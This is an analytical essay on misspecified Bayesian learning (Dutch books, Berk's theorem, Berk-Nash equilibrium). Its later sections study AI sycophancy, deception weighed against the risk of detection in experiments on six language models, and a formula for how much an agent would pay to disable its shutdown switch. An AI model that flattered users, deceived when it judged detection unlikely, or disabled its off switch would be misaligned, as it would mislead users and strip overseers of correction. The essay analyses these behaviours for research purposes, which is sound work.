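In their framework, the bets are about a set of states, such as which of three doors hides a car. Evidence arrives in steps, and a bookmaker offers one bet in each situation the agent might reach, called a contingency. Let $p(h \mid s)$ be the true probability of reaching contingency *h* if the state is *s*, and let $\mu(s \mid h)$ be the probability the agent gives to *s* on reaching *h*. The states have no true probabilities, so no prior over them is right or wrong, but the agent can be wrong about the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each state.

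An agent with wrong likelihoods is misspecified in the sense used so far, even if it lists all the right states. A complete hypothesis about its environment consists of a state and an account of how that state produces evidence. If the agent attaches a false account to every state, none of its hypotheses is true.

A bet pays the agent $g(s \mid h)$, which may be negative, and the agent accepts if it expects a gain, that is, if

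$$\sum_{s} \mu(s \mid h)\,g(s \mid h) > 0.$$

A sure-loss Dutch book is a set of acceptable bets that never leaves the agent ahead, in any state and with any evidence that the state can produce, and that leaves it behind in at least one case. An expected-loss Dutch book only has to satisfy

$$\sum_{h} p(h \mid s)\,g(s \mid h) \le 0 \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

with a strict loss for at least one state. Here the agent may win after some pieces of evidence, as long as it doesn't gain on average. Catonini and Lanzani suggest imagining a large population facing the same state, whose members see different evidence. Some members win, but the population as a whole can't come out ahead.

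### Bayes' rule and sure losses

By the first theorem, an agent is safe from any set of bets that guarantees a loss if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule using some likelihoods, which may be false. Equivalently, its present belief must be a weighted average of the beliefs it might hold next.

In Catonini and Lanzani's example of a violation, a man called Larry takes a bus to see fireworks, which are at the square, the marina or the park. In this version, his bus never takes him to the right place. Before the trip, Larry gives the marina a probability of 2/3. When he arrives and finds no fireworks, he splits his belief evenly between the other two places. His probability for the marina therefore drops to either 1/2 or zero, and no average of those numbers is 2/3. Restated in terms of tickets, their bets start with the bookmaker selling him a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the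 fireworks are at the marina. If he ends up at the square or the park, she buys it back for 55 cents, which is more than he now thinks it is worth, and he loses 5 cents. If he ends up at the marina, the ticket is worthless and he loses 60 cents.

The general proof uses Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. If the present belief is not an average of the possible next beliefs, the lemma implies that there is a bet that looks good now and whose reverse will look good later, whatever the evidence turns out to be. The bookmaker offers the bet now and its reverse later, adjusting the stakes slightly so that she makes a profit.

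For the other direction, suppose the agent updates by Bayes' rule using likelihoods $\tilde{p}$. Its initial belief and $\tilde{p}$ together form a single probability function over states and sequences of evidence. Under that function, every bet the agent accepts has a positive expected value, so the total does too. The agent therefore makes a net gain in at least one case to which it assigns positive probability. This is the classical argument, and it doesn't use the true likelihoods, just as checking an arbitrary prior against Savage's postulates didn't require the true probabilities.

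### When the evidence has ruled a state out

That proof finds a winning case among those the agent considers possible. But a sure-loss book, as Catonini and Lanzani define it, only has to make the agent lose in the cases that really are possible. Their theorem therefore assumes that an agent never gives weight to a state its evidence has ruled out. Without this assumption, a misspecified learner can suffer a sure loss.

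Suppose a blood test always detects an illness and never gives a positive result to a healthy person. A patient thinks he has an even chance of being ill, and he wrongly believes that 5% of healthy people test positive. After a positive result, he still thinks there is a 1/21 chance that he is healthy. A bookmaker offers him a bet that pays him 100 dollars if he is healthy and loses him one dollar if he is ill. He accepts because he expects to gain nearly four dollars, but he is certain to lose a dollar, since only ill people test positive.

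This is an exception to the claim that wrong models don't lead to sure losses, but it doesn't make the patient incoherent. His beliefs fit a single probability function, and he updated it by Bayes' rule. If the test did have false positives, the bet would be a bargain. His loss is certain only because of a fact about the test that he doesn't know, whereas the man who paid $1.02 for a dollar could have worked out his loss from the two prices. A sure loss shows inconsistency only if the agent would lose in every case it considers possible.

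An agent can also make the opposite mistake and rule out a state that is possible. Someone certain that a coin has two heads might agree to pay a dollar if it lands tails and get nothing if it lands heads, since she sees no difference between accepting and refusing. Catonini and Lanzani exclude such cases by assuming that agents decline bets when their expected gain is zero. This is again the problem of events with probability zero, and the assumption keeps it out of the theorems without solving it.

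### Average losses and the true likelihoods

The second theorem sets a higher standard. An agent is immune to expected-loss books exactly when it derives all its beliefs by Bayes' rule from one lexicographic prior, using the true likelihoods.

A lexicographic prior is a ranked list of theories, each assigning probabilities to its own set of states. The agent uses the first theory until the evidence rules out every state in it, then moves to the next. Someone certain that a coin has two heads might keep "the coin is fair" as her second theory. If the coin lands tails, she then believes it is fair. With an ordinary prior that gave tails zero probability, updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero, leaving her new belief undefined.

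To see why the true likelihoods matter, suppose an agent has an ordinary prior $\pi$ that gives every state some weight, and uses the true likelihoods. Let $P(h)$ be the probability it gives beforehand to reaching contingency *h*. Bayes' rule says that $P(h)\,\mu(s \mid h) = \pi(s)\,p(h \mid s)$, so

$$\sum_{s} \pi(s) \sum_{h} p(h \mid s)\,g(s \mid h) = \sum_{h} P(h) \sum_{s} \mu(s \mid h)\,g(s \mid h).$$

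The right side is positive if the agent accepts any bets, because it expects to gain from each one. The left side is the bets' actual payoff averaged over the states, which can't be positive if the agent gains nothing on average in any state. Since the two sides are equal, no expected-loss book exists. For a lexicographic prior, the proof repeats this step for each theory on the list. If the agent updates with false likelihoods, the two sides need not be equal, and the argument fails.

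To prove that the condition is necessary, Catonini and Lanzani take the agent's odds between two states after some evidence and divide out the true likelihoods. This gives the prior odds that someone using the true likelihoods would have needed to reach the same belief. If the agent meets the condition, these implied odds agree wherever we calculate them. If it doesn't, we can find a loop of states around which the implied odds, each between one state and the next, don't multiply to one. A bookmaker can then spread bets around the loop so that the agent likes each bet but loses on average, much as a currency trader can profit from exchange rates that don't multiply to one.

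Catonini and Lanzani call beliefs that pass this test "completely coherent". The name could mislead, because the test uses the true likelihoods and so also requires accuracy. A Bayesian learner with false likelihoods fails it even if its beliefs are consistent with one another.

### The Monty Hall bets

Their variation on the Monty Hall problem is an example. A car is behind one of three doors, A, B or C, and goats are behind the other two. The host secretly assigns the contestant a door at random. He then goes backwards through the cycle A, B, C from the assigned door and opens the first door he reaches that doesn't hide the car. The contestant sees only which door he opens.

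For example, if the car is behind B and the assigned door is B, the host opens A. If the assigned door is C, he skips B and opens A. If the assigned door is A, he opens C. The other cases work the same way.

| Car behind | Host opens A | Host opens B | Host opens C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The contestant knows that the car can't be behind the open door, but gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2. He would be right if the host chose at random between the doors with goats. In fact, after the host opens A, the car is twice as likely to be behind B as behind C, assuming each door was equally likely to hide it at the start.

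The bookmaker offers a bet on C if the host opens A, on A if the host opens B, and on B if the host opens C. Each bet pays the contestant 3 if he wins and costs him 2 if he loses. The contestant expects to gain 0.5 per bet. But wherever the car is, he wins only a third of the time, so on average he loses 1/3 per bet (3 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = −1/3).

The book also works with tickets that pay 1, at any price between 1/3 and 1/2. At a price of 0.45, the contestant expects to gain 0.05. If the car is behind C, the host opens A with probability 1/3, and the contestant then buys a ticket on C and gains 0.55. The host opens B with probability 2/3, and the contestant then buys a ticket on A and loses 0.45. He loses about 0.12 on average, and the average is the same if the car is behind A or B. He isn't certain to lose, since he sometimes wins wherever the car is.

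After the host opens A, the contestant considers B and C equally likely, even though the host opens A twice as often when the car is behind B as when it is behind C. Someone who knew this would reach the same belief only if he had started out thinking C twice as likely as B. By the same reasoning, the contestant's belief after B opens implies that A was twice as likely as C, and therefore four times as likely as B. But his belief after C opens implies that B was twice as likely as A. These prior odds conflict only because we calculated them with the true likelihoods. The likelihoods the contestant actually uses give even prior odds in every comparison, so his own beliefs do not conflict.

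The contestant's mistake is to update only on the fact that the car isn't behind A. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, crediting a 1985 paper by Shafer, explains that people should update on having learned that fact rather than the others they might have learned. The correct update depends on the procedure that produced the information, and the contestant has the wrong model of that procedure.

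More sophisticated reasoning can make things worse. In the usual Monty Hall problem, switching away from your assigned door wins two times in three. A second contestant remembers this and correctly works out that if A opens, his assigned door is probably B. He concludes that the car is more likely to be behind C, when it is actually more likely to be behind B. If he combines the two probabilities as though they were independent, he gives C a probability of 5/9. He would then pay up to 0.55 for a ticket that wins a third of the time.

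### What the bookmaker has to know

Unlike the contestant, the bookmaker in the Monty Hall game knows how the host chooses doors, but she doesn't need to know this exactly. Catonini and Lanzani prove that the worse an agent's beliefs fit the bookmaker's likelihoods, the larger the errors the bookmaker's model can contain without making the book fail. In this game, she can design bets that work even if she is wrong about the relative likelihoods by any factor less than two.

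It also matters whether the bookmaker can see the evidence. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, study a bookmaker who knows how an agent updates but can't see what it has observed, and so must make the same offer whatever the agent has seen. They find that, on average, this bookmaker can take unlimited amounts from an agent that overreacts to evidence but nothing from one that underreacts.

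Suppose a state is equally likely to be good or bad, and a signal matches it 70% of the time. An agent believes the signal is 90% accurate. A bookmaker offers a bet that pays 1 if the state is good and costs 4 if it is bad. After a good signal, the agent accepts because it expects to gain 0.5, but it loses 0.5 on average. After a bad signal, it declines. The bookmaker can multiply the stakes by any number.

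A second agent believes the signal is only 60% accurate. Whichever signal it sees, it accepts a bet that wins 1.6 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. On average, the agent really loses 0.22 on this bet after a bad signal and gains 0.82 after a good one. A bookmaker who can't see the signal can't offer the bet only after bad signals. If she could see it, she could do that and offer a mirror-image bet on the bad state after good signals, and the agent would lose 0.22 on average in either state. Both agents have wrong models, and both are open to an expected-loss book in Catonini and Lanzani's sense, but the second is safe from a bookmaker who can't see its evidence.

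An agent may also never find out that its model is costing it money. Catonini and Lanzani imagine a startup that treats each milestone it reaches or misses as independent of the last, when successes and failures come in streaks. The startup eventually learns correctly whether it is a good or a bad company, and its long-run success rate matches its model's prediction exactly, so by the usual criteria in the learning literature it never has a reason to change the model. In the meantime, it reads too much into streaks. After success, failure, failure and success, it considers itself equally likely to be good or bad and sells itself for 0.51, although it is worth about 0.524 given even prior odds and the true likelihoods. After four successes in a row, it puts the probability of being bad at 1/17, when the correct figure is about 1/8, and accepts cheap debt that would hand over half the company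 if it turned out to be bad. Together, the two deals lose the startup money on average, whether it is good or bad.

### Bob and Omega

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents a different game under the heading "Dutch Booking Bayesians". The game has two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. An agent called Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and what Bob, a Bayesian, will say, chooses one question to ask him. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. He gains $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong.

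Bob thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5, or 5 cents a round. But his answers to the two questions would both be right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega asks a question he will get wrong. He therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75).

The post overstates Bob's loss by calling it guaranteed or sure. Bob wins $1.10 in a quarter of the rounds. His chance of being ahead is still about 8% after ten rounds, and it is less than one in a million after a hundred. A long series of games makes a loss almost certain, as it does for a roulette player. The case is also a little weaker than Catonini and Lanzani's expected-loss books, which lose on average in every state, because Bob wins if he always says yes and both answers happen to be yes.

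Bob loses because he has a false belief about how Omega selects questions. He thinks Omega's choice between the two questions gives him no information about whether he will answer correctly, so he attributes every loss to bad luck. If he had given even a one in a thousand chance to the hypothesis that Omega chooses questions he will get wrong, he would eventually stop betting. After sixty rounds with the typical fifteen wins, that hypothesis would be more than twice as likely as his original one.

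Bob can avoid losing money without believing that his answer somehow affects the truth, although the example is meant to show that he can't. Once Omega has asked a question, the true answer is fixed. Any single probability function that doesn't depend on what Bob says must give either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2, and at these odds that is enough to make him bet. But if Bob thinks about the game beforehand, he can include in his model that his habits affect Omega's prediction, and that the prediction affects which question Omega asks. He will then calculate that playing costs him 47.5 cents a round, and he can commit himself to refusing.

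Bob could also toss a coin to choose each answer. If Omega can't predict the coin, Bob will be right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and his estimate of 5 cents a round will be correct. Omega's profit therefore depends entirely on knowing something Bob doesn't take into account.

Infra-Bayesianism, the rival framework mentioned earlier, offers another way to avoid losing bets. In the example, the infra-Bayesian agent Ingrid has a set of probability functions covering the different ways that Omega might choose questions. As Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an agent of this kind picks the action with the best worst-case expected value. For any answers Ingrid might give, some function in the set has Omega choosing questions that she will get wrong, so the worst-case expected value of betting is negative. Refusing is worth zero under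 every function, so she refuses. Because she doesn't know how Omega chooses, she would also refuse if it were tossing a coin, and would then forgo an average gain of 5 cents a round.

### Inconsistent or out-informed

The losses in these examples come from either inconsistency or missing information. The man who pays $1.02 for a dollar is inconsistent, and he could discover this by comparing his own prices. The woman with the barometer could discover the same problem by comparing her plans. A bookmaker can exploit either of them without knowing anything about the world that they don't. The Monty Hall contestant would find nothing wrong if he checked his beliefs against one another. He loses to someone who knows more about how the host chooses doors, and until he learns this himself, each bet is a good one according to everything he believes.

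We can't tell from how often or how much an agent loses whether its model is wrong or its preferences are inconsistent. The coin learner's beliefs are consistent, but at slightly better than even odds it would bet on each of its guesses and lose every time against the alternating coin. The woman with the barometer loses only 2 cents, but she loses them because her plans conflict.

An expected-loss book doesn't by itself show whether an agent is inconsistent or only misinformed, because both kinds of agent are open to such books. In Catonini and Lanzani's main version of the fireworks story, each of Larry's three buses is equally likely to come first, wherever the fireworks are. If he arrives at the wrong place, he becomes 75% sure that the previous bus would have taken him to the right one, so he accepts a bet that wins 9 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Wherever the fireworks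 are, he has a one in three chance of seeing them and making no bet, a one in three chance of winning 9, and a one in three chance of losing 10, so on average he loses a third of a unit. He would accept the same bets whether he is inconsistent, with no single prior behind his three possible beliefs, or consistent but misinformed, with a prior that wrongly relates the buses' arrival times to where the fireworks are.

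## What a misspecified learner comes to believe and do

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that, if the observations are independent, a misspecified learner comes to believe whichever of its hypotheses fit the data best. Economists have since extended his result to agents whose choices affect what they observe. These agents may settle on a poor action that produces no evidence against it, or switch between two actions forever. In both cases, each choice can be the best one given what the agent believes at the time.

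### Berk's theorem

Let $Q(y)$ be the true probability of an observation *y*, and let $Q_\theta(y)$ be its probability according to hypothesis θ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

$$K(\theta) = \sum_{y} Q(y) \ln \frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}.$$

This is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with θ instead of *Q*. It is zero if θ gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. The best-fitting hypothesis is the one with the smallest divergence.

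Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses, θ and θ′, by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. In logarithms, the odds after *t* observations are

$$\ln \frac{P_t(\theta)}{P_t(\theta')} = \ln \frac{P_0(\theta)}{P_0(\theta')} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln \frac{Q_\theta(y_i)}{Q_{\theta'}(y_i)}.$$

The observations are independent and identically distributed, so by the law of large numbers the average term in the sum approaches its expected value, $K(\theta') - K(\theta)$. The sum therefore grows roughly as *t* times this difference in divergence, while the prior contributes only a fixed amount. If θ fits better, the odds in its favour grow exponentially.

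This is nearly the whole proof when there are finitely many hypotheses, but a continuum requires more conditions. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, assume that the hypotheses form a closed and bounded set, that similar hypotheses give similar probabilities, and that the prior density stays above some positive minimum. They also limit how far any hypothesis can be from the truth about a single observation. This rules out hypotheses that assign zero probability to something possible, so Bayes' rule never divides by zero. Under these conditions, the learner's probability for any closed set of hypotheses that excludes the best-fitting ones shrinks exponentially.

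In one of their examples, a learner watches a fair coin but considers only four probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the true distribution are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, respectively, so 0.6 fits best. If the learner starts with equal priors and sees fifty heads in a hundred flips, it will think 0.6 nearly 800 times as probable as 0.3, the next best. More flips will make it more certain that the probability is 0.6, although the true value is 0.5.

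If two hypotheses fit equally well, the learner may never settle on either. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two values for the probability of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, and initially thinks them equally likely. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference is a random walk, which reaches every integer again and again. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the learner is more than 99.99% sure of 3/4. Later, tails will be ten ahead and it will be just as sure of 1/4. Different priors on the two hypotheses don't prevent these swings.

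The learner doesn't expect this. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob shows that a Bayesian learner is certain in advance that its beliefs will settle. But as Esponda and Pouzo point out, this certainty comes from the learner's own prior, and the theorem doesn't cover data from a source outside the hypothesis class.

### How this differs from merging of opinions

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that two people whose priors both contain a grain of truth will eventually agree about what comes next, and be right. Statisticians call this merging of opinions. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that a learner's belief concentrates on the truth if its prior gives weight to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the data can distinguish the truth from the alternatives.

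In Berk's theorem, the smallest divergence is above zero, so the learner that settles on 0.6 will have an extra log loss of 0.02 per flip forever. Another learner with the same four hypotheses and a different prior will also settle on 0.6, which is false. A learner whose only hypotheses are 0.3 and 0.9 will become certain of 0.3. She and the first learner could watch the same coin for years and each become more certain that the other is wrong.

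Berk's theorem, unlike merging of opinions, requires independent observations, so it doesn't cover the earlier coin whose runs keep doubling in length.

### When choices affect the evidence

An agent's actions influence what it observes, and therefore which hypothesis fits best. Suppose a woman buying used cars doesn't realise that owners of good cars turn down low offers. If she makes low offers, she gets bad cars and concludes that most used cars are bad, so she keeps making low offers. If she had started with high offers, she would have got better cars and formed a higher opinion of the market. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) includes buyers of this kind among its applications.

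They measure fit by weighting each action by how often the agent has taken it. If $\sigma(x)$ is the share of the time the agent has chosen action *x*, the divergence of hypothesis θ is

$$K(\theta, \sigma) = \sum_{x} \sigma(x) \sum_{y} Q(y \mid x) \ln \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about it and still fit perfectly. Esponda and colleagues prove that beliefs concentrate on hypotheses whose divergence is close to the minimum for the agent's past mix of actions, even if the agent's behaviour never settles. So the agent's past choices determine its beliefs, at least approximately, and those beliefs determine its next choice.

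Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, define the points where this process can come to rest. For a single agent, a mix of actions is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data produced by that mix, and under which every action in the mix maximizes expected utility. In a game, the same must hold for every player. The definition requires expected-utility maximization, so an agent in equilibrium chooses consistently however wrong its model is.

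If the players' models are correct, Berk-Nash equilibrium covers both Nash equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players are right about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would have happened had they acted differently. For example, someone may never try oysters because he wrongly believes he hates them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) extends the concept to wrong models, so the name doesn't always imply that the players' models are correct. The paper also notes that Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only the best available fit, even if it is imperfect, and assumes that agents take their models at face value, whereas other decision rules allow for doubt. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk--Nash Equilibria* (2026) covers agents that plan over an unlimited future.

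Behaviour doesn't always reach an equilibrium, so Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, propose a broader concept. A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of play within the set. The rationalizable actions are those in the largest such set. One can find them by starting with all the actions, removing any that would not be optimal under any belief the remaining actions could lead to, and repeating until no more can be removed. Every action the agent takes infinitely often is in this set, but the set can also include actions the agent eventually gives up for good.

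### Nyarko's seller

In 1991, the economist Yaw Nyarko published an example of a seller who never settles on a price. As Esponda and colleagues describe it, the seller wrongly assumes that a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by a fixed percentage.

A simpler example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. A seller whose goods cost her nothing can charge $2 or $4. She considers two hypotheses, that her customers are keen and that they are thrifty.

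| | Chance of a sale at $2 | Chance of a sale at $4 | Average revenue at $2 | Average revenue at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are keen | 0.8 | 0.6 | $1.60 | $2.40 |
| Customers are thrifty | 0.7 | 0.3 | $1.40 | $1.20 |
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.3 | $1.60 | $1.20 |

When she charges $2, customers buy exactly as often as keen customers would. She becomes more confident that they are keen, and once she puts the probability above 1/5, $4 looks like the better price. When she charges $4, they buy exactly as often as thrifty customers would, so her confidence that they are keen drops below 1/5 and she goes back to $2. This repeats forever because each price produces evidence that the other is better.

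Her price never settles, but the share of the time she charges each price converges. A customer at $4 shifts her odds about seven times as much, on average, as a customer at $2, so she ends up charging $2 about 88% of the time. With this mix, the two hypotheses fit equally well, and at a probability of 1/5 she is indifferent between the two prices, so the mix is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Esponda and colleagues prove that the frequencies also converge in some of Nyarko's examples where the price does not. They also construct a case with three actions where even the frequencies cycle.

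The seller would earn more by always charging $2. But she changes her price only after seeing new evidence, and she picks the price that is best given her current beliefs.

### Flattery and honesty

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, an agent whose only goal is the user's approval answers a user who holds a false belief. It can flatter the user by agreeing or be honest and correct the mistake.

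The agent thinks flattery wins approval with some unknown probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ. This rules out a user who usually approves of both answers, or of neither. If flattery usually works, the agent concludes that honesty usually fails. The model is misspecified unless the two true rates add up to one.

Let $p_S$ be the true approval rate for flattery (sycophancy) and $p_H$ the true rate for honesty. If a share *f* of the agent's answers are flattery, the best-fitting value is

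$$\theta^* = f\,p_S + (1 - f)(1 - p_H).$$

θ* is the fraction of the agent's observations that are either approval of flattery or disapproval of honesty, which count as the same evidence under its model. The agent prefers flattery if θ* is above 1/2 and honesty if it is below.

Suppose the true rates are 0.6 for flattery and 0.8 for honesty. An agent that knew these rates would always be honest, but this agent's conclusion depends on what it has been doing.

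| Share of flattery so far | Learned approval rate for flattery | Inferred approval rate for honesty | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Flattery |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.6 | Honesty |
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Honesty |

An agent that always flatters learns that flattery wins approval 60% of the time, infers that honesty would win it only 40% of the time, and keeps flattering. Its predictions match everything it sees, because it sees only the results of flattery and is right about those. The value θ = 0.2 would give the correct rate for honesty and lead to a better choice, but it fits the agent's data much worse. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures only how well a hypothesis predicts, so leading to a better choice does not count in favor of θ = 0.2.

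Occasional experiments don't help much. Suppose the agent has flattered 100 times and won approval 60 times. It then tries honesty ten times and wins approval eight times. An agent that kept a separate estimate for each answer would estimate 80% approval for honesty and 60% for flattery, and switch. This agent counts the eight approvals of honesty as evidence against flattery and the two disapprovals as evidence for it. Its estimate for flattery falls only to 62/110, or about 0.56, so it goes back to flattering. At honesty's true approval rate, it would need 34 honest answers to change its mind.

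The 75% mix is also a Berk-Nash equilibrium, since the agent is then indifferent, but it is unstable. A little more flattery raises θ* above 1/2 and leads to even more flattery, while a little more honesty does the opposite. A result of Esponda and colleagues implies that the agent's behaviour has zero probability of converging to this mix. It will settle on either flattery or honesty, depending on its prior and the outcomes it happens to see early on.

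The wrong model does no harm in some environments. If the true approval rates are 0.2 for flattery and 0.7 for honesty, the misspecified agent still ends up honest. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only rationalizable action exactly when its approval rate is above 1/2 and that of flattery is below 1/2, so it isn't enough for honesty to have the higher rate. They apply the same equations to hallucination, replacing flattery with a fluent falsehood and honesty with a less polished truth.

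### When neither answer is stable

Now suppose the true rates are 0.2 for flattery and 0.4 for honesty. If the agent only flatters, it learns that flattery works 20% of the time and infers that honesty would work 80% of the time, so it switches. If it only gives honest answers, it learns that honesty works 40% of the time and infers that flattery would work 60% of the time, so it switches back. Both kinds of answer usually fail, but the agent is certain that one of them works at least half the time.

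Xu and colleagues call this a two-step cycle with no equilibrium, but they consider only pure actions, where the agent always gives the same answer. The original definition of equilibrium also allows mixtures, and flattering 25% of the time is an equilibrium, with θ* = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1/2. The reasoning Esponda and colleagues apply to a similar example implies that the agent's long-run share of flattery converges to 25%, although it never stops switching. It then wins approval 35% of the time, compared with 40% if it were always honest.

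The agent always prefers approval to disapproval, and at any moment it ranks the two answers by a single estimate. It switches answers only because new evidence has changed that estimate. Omohundro's traveller, by contrast, has circular preferences, so he wants to leave whichever city he is in even though he has learned nothing new. The agent could list in advance which answer it would prefer after every possible record of approvals, and it would never need to revise the list.

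Someone who charged the agent a small fee for each switch could collect it repeatedly, though at longer and longer intervals as evidence accumulated. The agent pays each time because it expects the other answer to win more approval, and it expects to stop switching eventually. It pays because it is mistaken about the user, not because its preferences are circular, though the two might look the same from the outside.

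### Deception and the fear of getting caught

In Xu and colleagues' second model, the agent can deceive at the risk of punishment. It earns 100 points if it deceives undetected, loses 100 if it is caught, and always earns 10 for honesty. If the probability of getting caught is *p*, deception earns 100 − 200*p* points on average, so it beats honesty when *p* is below 0.45.

The agent considers only values of *p* within some interval, and its beliefs depend on where the interval lies. Suppose the highest risk it considers is 0.1. If it gets caught every time, its best-fitting hypothesis is still 0.1, so it expects to gain 80 points from each attempt but loses 100. An agent that considers no risk below 0.9 never tries deception, even if nobody is watching. Here a wrong model makes the agent safer, although its goal is the same.

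If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6 and the true risk is 0.5, the agent isn't misspecified. It may stay honest because it fears getting caught and never tests that fear. Xu and colleagues call this "brittle alignment" because deception remains rationalizable. But a Bayesian agent that kept deceiving would learn that the risk was 0.5 and stop. So the rationalizable set can include an action that the agent won't keep taking.

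### Experiments on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They put a record of recent choices and results into each prompt, without retraining the models. For this they relied on earlier theoretical work that treats a model's use of such a record as approximate Bayesian updating.

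In the first experiment, a user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between agreeing and correcting. Xu and colleagues prompted the model to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to look at what had earned a reward so far. They varied the reward rates for agreeing and correcting over a 10 × 10 grid. At each point, they ran ten sequences of 50 choices, showing the model only its ten most recent results, and measured its behaviour near the end of each sequence. The two experiments together produced more than 1.5 million choices.

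The results broadly matched the theory:

| Reward rates | Prediction | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery below 1/2, honesty above | Honesty | The median rate of flattery was near zero in all six models |
| Flattery above 1/2, honesty below | Flattery | The models flattered almost all the time |
| Both above 1/2 | Either answer can persist | Results varied widely, and models often got stuck on flattery |
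| Both below 1/2 | Continual switching | Models switched more often than under any other reward rates |

The second experiment used the deception game, with 11 true risks from 0 to 1 and three system prompts. Models given a prompt describing the agent as an optimistic hacker who puts the risk below 10% deceived nearly 100% of the time, even when they were almost certain to get caught. Those given a prompt describing a pessimistic security researcher who puts the risk above 90% almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. The third prompt told the models to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. These models deceived less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop entirely once it passed 0.45.

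### Whether the models hold these beliefs

The experiments show that the models' behaviour fits the theory, but not that the models hold the beliefs it attributes to them. Xu and colleagues did not measure the models' estimates of the two reward rates. They assumed that training on human feedback had taught the models to treat approval and agreement as the same thing.

They say their results "definitively" rule out standard equilibrium models, but their benchmark is an agent that already knows both reward rates. A fairer benchmark would be an agent that has the right hypothesis class but has to learn the rates. Suppose an agent keeps a separate estimate for each answer, starts out treating all rates as equally likely, remembers only its last ten results, and always gives the answer that looks better. If flattery succeeds more than half the time, the agent sticks with it, because its estimate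 for the untried answer is 1/2. If both answers usually fail, it switches to honesty, gradually forgets flattery's failures, and tries flattery again. This agent isn't misspecified, but it would produce broadly the same pattern across the four sets of reward rates.

If the last ten answers were all flattery, the agent with separate estimates and the agent with a single parameter would make the same choice next, but they would differ in what they believe about honesty. After six approvals in ten, for example, the first would give honesty a 1/2 chance of approval and the second 5/12. One could ask the models for this estimate, or show them honest answers failing and check whether they become more optimistic about flattery. Either test would give stronger evidence than their choices between two answers.

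The short memory may also explain why some models in the deception game kept deceiving when the risk was above 0.45. A Bayesian agent with a full record would eventually stop, but after ten honest choices in a row, a model that is shown only its last ten results no longer has any evidence of getting caught.

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues wrote the beliefs into the prompts. The optimistic prompt includes the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that ignores its failures may just be following instructions. The results suggest that these models can act in line with a stated estimate of risk, but not that they would form such an estimate themselves. The pessimistic prompt also includes "Safety is your highest priority", which changes the agent's goal as well as its beliefs. There was almost no deception under that prompt, but we can't tell how much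 of the caution came from a wrong model and how much from a different preference.

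## How an agent with a wrong model still pursues self-preservation and resources

The language models in the deception game mostly acted on the risk estimate in their prompts, whatever the real risk was. Similarly, a planning agent protects itself if its own model predicts that doing so will help its goal, even if that prediction is false. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses the standard example of a system that always acts to produce the most paperclips. The system has a strong incentive to preserve itself, provided it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it. A wrong model may therefore leave this incentive intact, remove it, or direct it at something useless, depending on what the model gets wrong.

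### The coin guesser and its switch

Suppose the learner that guesses wrong on every flip of the alternating coin earns one point for each correct guess. It discounts by 0.9 a round, so a point next round is worth 0.9 points now. Before each later round, there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch it off for good. The learner assigns this risk the correct probability, and it can give up points now to disable the switch.

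If it expects *r* points a round, its future is worth *r*(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10*r*, with the switch disabled. If the switch works, the learner also has a 0.9 chance of surviving from each round to the next, so the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and its future is worth *r*/0.19, or about 5.26*r*. With discount factor γ and shutdown chance *q*, the most it will pay is

$$\text{price} = r\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}\right].$$

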